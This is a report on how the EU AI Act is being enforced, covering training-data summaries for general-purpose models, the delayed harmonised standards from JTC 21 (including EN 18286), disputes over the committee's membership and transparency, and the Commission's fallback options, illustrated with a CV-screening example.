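Many summaries then appeared as enforcement approached. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, reported on 7 August that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI had all published at least one. By December, AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to lack one, roughly double the August totals. New releases account for part of the increase, and some of the added summaries cover old Microsoft models that did not need one until August 2027. Still, the timing suggests that the prospect of fines prompted developers to publish summaries when the legal duty alone had not.

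The fines have done less to improve quality. In August the lab found that no company had named the websites it crawled, although the template calls for them. Many companies said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which version. Others wrote that they "may" filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether they did. In December every graded summary from OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ for usefulness, while Pleias, a small French developer, received the top grade.

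These grades reflect the lab's own reading of the law, and two of the three researchers behind the March article belong to the lab (the third works for the Mozilla Foundation), so the evidence comes largely from one source. The AI Office has not yet settled what counts as "sufficiently detailed". It sent its first formal requests for information to model suppliers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If a summary is inadequate, the office can demand corrections and impose a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Its capacity to check many models closely is more doubtful, because the unit that evaluates them has 36 people, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

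## European standards that fill in the AI Act, and why they are late

Annex IV requires the CV-screening firm to report how accurate its system is for particular groups of applicants, but it does not specify which measure to use or how to run the test. The EU planned to settle such details through harmonised standards, but JTC 21 has so far completed only one of the standards the Commission requested for high-risk systems.

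### From the Commission's request to the presumption of conformity

The Commission first sends CEN and CENELEC a formal request, which they may decline. If they accept, working groups in JTC 21 write the drafts. According to the European Commission, seven of its officials had observer status there in February 2026, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. The observers explain the law to the experts and point out problems early, but they have no vote.

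Once a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC open a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body. Their national members then hold a formal vote. The Commission checks the approved text against the Act and its own request. It can hire outside consultants for this but has chosen to use its own staff for the AI standards. They check whether the tests in a standard are reproducible and whether its wording leaves room for arbitrary choices. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, after which the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation.

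The Commission cannot write a standard, but it can block one that does not fit the law. It says that it has no power to interfere with the technical content. Legal and technical questions are hard to separate in practice, because a weak test for bias is a technical choice that also fails to protect applicants. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and the way they fitted together.

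### What JTC 21 must write about documentation

The current request, M/613, lists ten subjects. Five largely determine what a provider writes down. The other five are risk management, human oversight, robustness, cybersecurity and conformity assessment. The table draws on the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) and the European Parliament's timeline of October 2026.

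| Documentation matter | Legal requirement | Requested standard | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of the system's operation | Article 12 | Record-keeping | Under development |
| Data quality and governance | Article 10 | Data governance | Under development |
| Accuracy levels and metrics | Article 15 | Accuracy | Under development |
| Instructions for use | Article 13 | Transparency | Under development |
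| Quality management records | Article 17 | Quality management | EN 18286, cited on 14 October |
| Technical documentation as a whole | Article 11 and Annex IV | No separate standard | Depends on the other standards |

The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to make sure that the other standards, particularly the one on quality management, fully cover the technical documentation requirements in Article 11, instead of asking for a separate standard on them. Europe will therefore have no single standard template for this documentation like those NIST is drafting for models and datasets. Annex IV still lists the required contents, and the Commission remains responsible for the simplified form for smaller companies.

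M/613 also limits how the committee can handle the subjects it did receive. A standard may not contradict the Act's definitions. It must contain an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements and identifies any relevant requirements it leaves out. Providers can use this annex to see where the presumption of conformity stops.

The Commission has not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It refers their suppliers to the Code of Practice instead, but the European Parliament notes that only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity. The screening firm may eventually have a harmonised standard to follow for its data governance, but the supplier of the underlying model has none for its documentation.

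### How the standards fell behind

The Commission sent its first request, M/593, in May 2023 and asked for the standards by April 2025. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. M/613 replaced the first request in June 2025 and set a deadline of 31 August, ten weeks later. That date was hardly realistic, since M/613 also gave the two bodies two months to update their work plan, and they missed the deadline. In October 2025 they set a new target of the last quarter of 2026.

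JTC 21's draft of EN 18286 dates from the same month. According to Digital Policy Alert, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, nearly 41 months after the first request. A week later, the European Parliament's research service still listed all the other standards as under development. Any draft that has not yet gone through enquiry will almost certainly miss the 2026 target. M/613 expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it.

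Legislators responded in July 2026 with an amending regulation that postponed the duties for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as lifts, to 2 August 2028. The regulation gives the late standards as one reason. It also mentions delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for assessing conformity, so the original dates might have been missed even if the standards had been on time.

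Several things slowed the committee down. For the first year it was writing standards for a law that legislators were still negotiating, and the Commission then had to revise its request to match the final text. The subject was also new. The standards must deal with risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and there is no settled way to measure, for example, how unfair a ranking of job applicants is. They also have to be consistent with one another. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 took its definition of risk from the planned risk management standard, which was still a working draft.

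Reaching consensus also takes time, especially in a committee that includes companies, academics, trade unions and consumer groups. But the schedule may have been the larger problem, because the Commission originally expected standards on ten subjects in less than two years. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) gives six years as the average time to set a European standard, which the Commission wants to cut to four. EN 18286 took less time than that average, if the average covers the same stages.

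### Whether speeding up weakened consensus

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes the exceptional measures of October 2025. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups for final comments. If the public enquiry on a draft was positive, CEN and CENELEC would skip the formal vote and deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard.

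These measures weaken two of the protections that make a consensus standard valuable. Experts who are already active are likely to be those whose employers can pay for their time. If the committee leaves comments for the next version, a text could also gain legal effect before anyone has answered the objections to it. Suppose a women's organisation pointed out in the enquiry that a proposed accuracy test would miss the gap in the CV example. The screening firm could still follow the standard and benefit from the presumption of conformity until a revision appeared.

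CEN and CENELEC say the measures are temporary and the process stays open, because the working groups see each draft and anyone can take part in the enquiry. The Commission's review also remains in place. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry with a sample of the October 2025 draft, records a formal vote on EN 18286 that closed on 11 June 2026, so that standard does not seem to have used the shortcut. The measures' effect on consensus will become clearer when the six delayed drafts go through the process.

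### What EN 18286 settles about documentation

EN 18286 mainly covers the process that produces the documentation. The October 2025 draft requires a provider to write down a strategy for complying with the Act. For each essential requirement, such as data governance or human oversight, the provider must choose how to show compliance. It can use a cited harmonised standard, a common specification, another standard, its own solution, or a combination. Other clauses deal with data management, the supply chain, changes to the system and serious incidents. An inspector could use these records to see who approved a test and why the provider chose it.

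The standard specifies much less about what the technical documentation must contain. The draft's clause on product documentation takes up less than a page. CEN-CENELEC presents EN 18286 chiefly as a way to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. Annex ZA of the standard defines how far it covers the Act's other requirements, including Article 11. A provider that follows EN 18286 would still need to work through Annex IV of the Act point by point to complete the technical documentation.

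The screening firm could adopt EN 18286 now. In its strategy, it would have to record that no cited standard yet covers data governance, accuracy or logging, and that it has therefore chosen its own methods. To measure the gap between men and women, it might compare the share of women among its top-ranked candidates with their share among all applicants. Or it might check whether women whom employers later rated highly had ranked as well as equally rated men. The two tests can give different results, and if an inspector preferred the other one, neither side would have a cited standard to support its choice.

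Waiting for the remaining standards is also risky. The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286 after its approval. If JTC 21 completed the accuracy standard in the summer of 2027 and the Commission's review took as long, the firm would have only weeks to repeat its tests before the duties began. The standard is voluntary, so the firm could skip the new tests, but it would then give up the presumption of conformity.

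### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

A firm that already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate still needs another management system standard, because the European Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 does not satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act. The Commission found fundamental differences in the concept of risk and in the purpose of the management system.

ISO management standards generally treat risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. For the screening firm, losing its largest customer is a risk in the ISO sense, whereas women losing interviews because of the ranking is a risk under the Act, even if every customer is satisfied. The draft of EN 18286 accordingly defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements and notes that this differs from standards that include customers' expectations.

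Despite the decision, a company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 can still reuse some of its procedures, because an annex to the draft shows how the draft's clauses correspond to those of the international standard. M/613 also allows European standards to build on international ones that are compatible with the Act. But a company that sells worldwide may now have to maintain two sets of evidence, which weakens the argument that international standards let developers document a system once for every market.

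### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It argued that JTC 21 was "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies", although its standards would have legal effect. It wanted the Commission to make public the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to require consultants to reveal their clients.

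The European Commission replied by citing a survey, launched in March 2025 by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. The survey does not settle the dispute, because the Commission has no official figures of its own and the committee's online platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. Some of the "independents" may be consultants who work for technology companies. A headcount also does not measure influence, since a large company can pay people to attend every meeting and draft the text that others discuss.

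Public-interest groups have a real presence in the standards work. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all the working groups. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the group responsible for risk and quality management. The EU gives ANEC an average of 1.37 million euros a year and the trade union body 366,000 euros, but these grants cover all their standards work, not only AI. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part still make it hard for such groups to contribute.

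It defends a central role for industry because companies have the technical knowledge and will use the standards. It also rejects applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude AI developers from JTC 21. This is a strong argument against banning experts who have an interest in the outcome, but it gives little reason to leave their employers unnamed.

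### Access to the standards and the drafting

Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice underlie the complaint. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and stressed the Commission's duty to monitor their preparation in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. Standards bodies sell the standards, so the second ruling affects their income as well as public access to the law.

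The Commission accepts both judgments but reads *Public.Resource.Org* narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. It says the ruling does not cover drafts and minutes before then, and that it must refuse to release them because release would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. On this reading, anyone should have been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since 14 October 2026, but by then it was too late to influence the text. People could comment earlier, during the public enquiry, but the German standards body charged for the draft.

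The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, thought the law less clear. The Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, points out that the Court has not decided whether the public interest extends to minutes, agendas and lists of participants. Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) credits the Commission with keeping the standards bodies accountable and reviewing the substance of their work. It also encourages the Commission to press them for more transparency and makes a series of suggestions.

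The decision clears the Commission of administrative failings but does not determine whether private bodies should write these rules. New legislation may change that debate. According to *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026), the Commission's October proposal for a new law on European standards includes transparency and inclusivity requirements. The Parliament and the Council have yet to agree on it.

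### Questions of value in a technical text

Someone has to decide how large a difference between men and women is acceptable in a hiring system, and neither better access nor engineering knowledge settles that question. If JTC 21 sets a limit, an unelected committee has made a political choice, but if it doesn't, each provider chooses for itself. The Commission's review adds to the pressure on the committee to set precise limits rather than general principles, because the review checklist discourages arbitrary choices.

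Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, researchers at the University of Oxford, argued that standards should require disclosure instead of settling value questions. A standard would specify minimum testing, documentation and public reporting, and people closer to each use of the system would judge whether the results were acceptable. In the CV example, the firm would have to report its results for men and women in a set format, and an employer and its works council could then decide whether to use the system.

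This suits a technical committee, which is better placed to define a comparable test than to decide what is fair. But choosing the test involves a judgement about fairness, as with the two ways of measuring the firm's ranking. Disclosure helps only if it reaches people who can act on it. A rejected applicant may see neither the technical documentation nor the instructions for use, and an employer happy with its shortlist has little reason to object on the applicant's behalf. Disclosure therefore works better alongside a legal limit on discrimination than in place of one.

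### The Commission's fallback

Article 41 lets the Commission write common specifications when suitable standards are missing. A provider that follows them gains a presumption of conformity, just as it would by following a cited standard. Common specifications would also address part of the complaint about private rule-making, because a public institution would adopt them openly and anyone could read them for free.

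The Commission has been reluctant to use this power. In February 2026 it said it was not planning any common specifications but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It said it would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that failed its review. It does not appear to have adopted any common specifications since, and the postponement has removed much of the immediate pressure to do so. Its reluctance is understandable, since its officials would need another source for the technical knowledge they now get from JTC 21, and companies might resist a text they had not helped to write.

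Guidance would be quicker, but it would not give the screening firm a presumption of conformity. The October proposal would clarify when the Commission can use common specifications across EU law and set firmer deadlines for the standards it requests. Even if legislators agree on it quickly, it may come too late for the high-risk duties that begin in December 2027. The Commission would need to adopt any common specifications by early June 2027 to give providers six months with a finished text.
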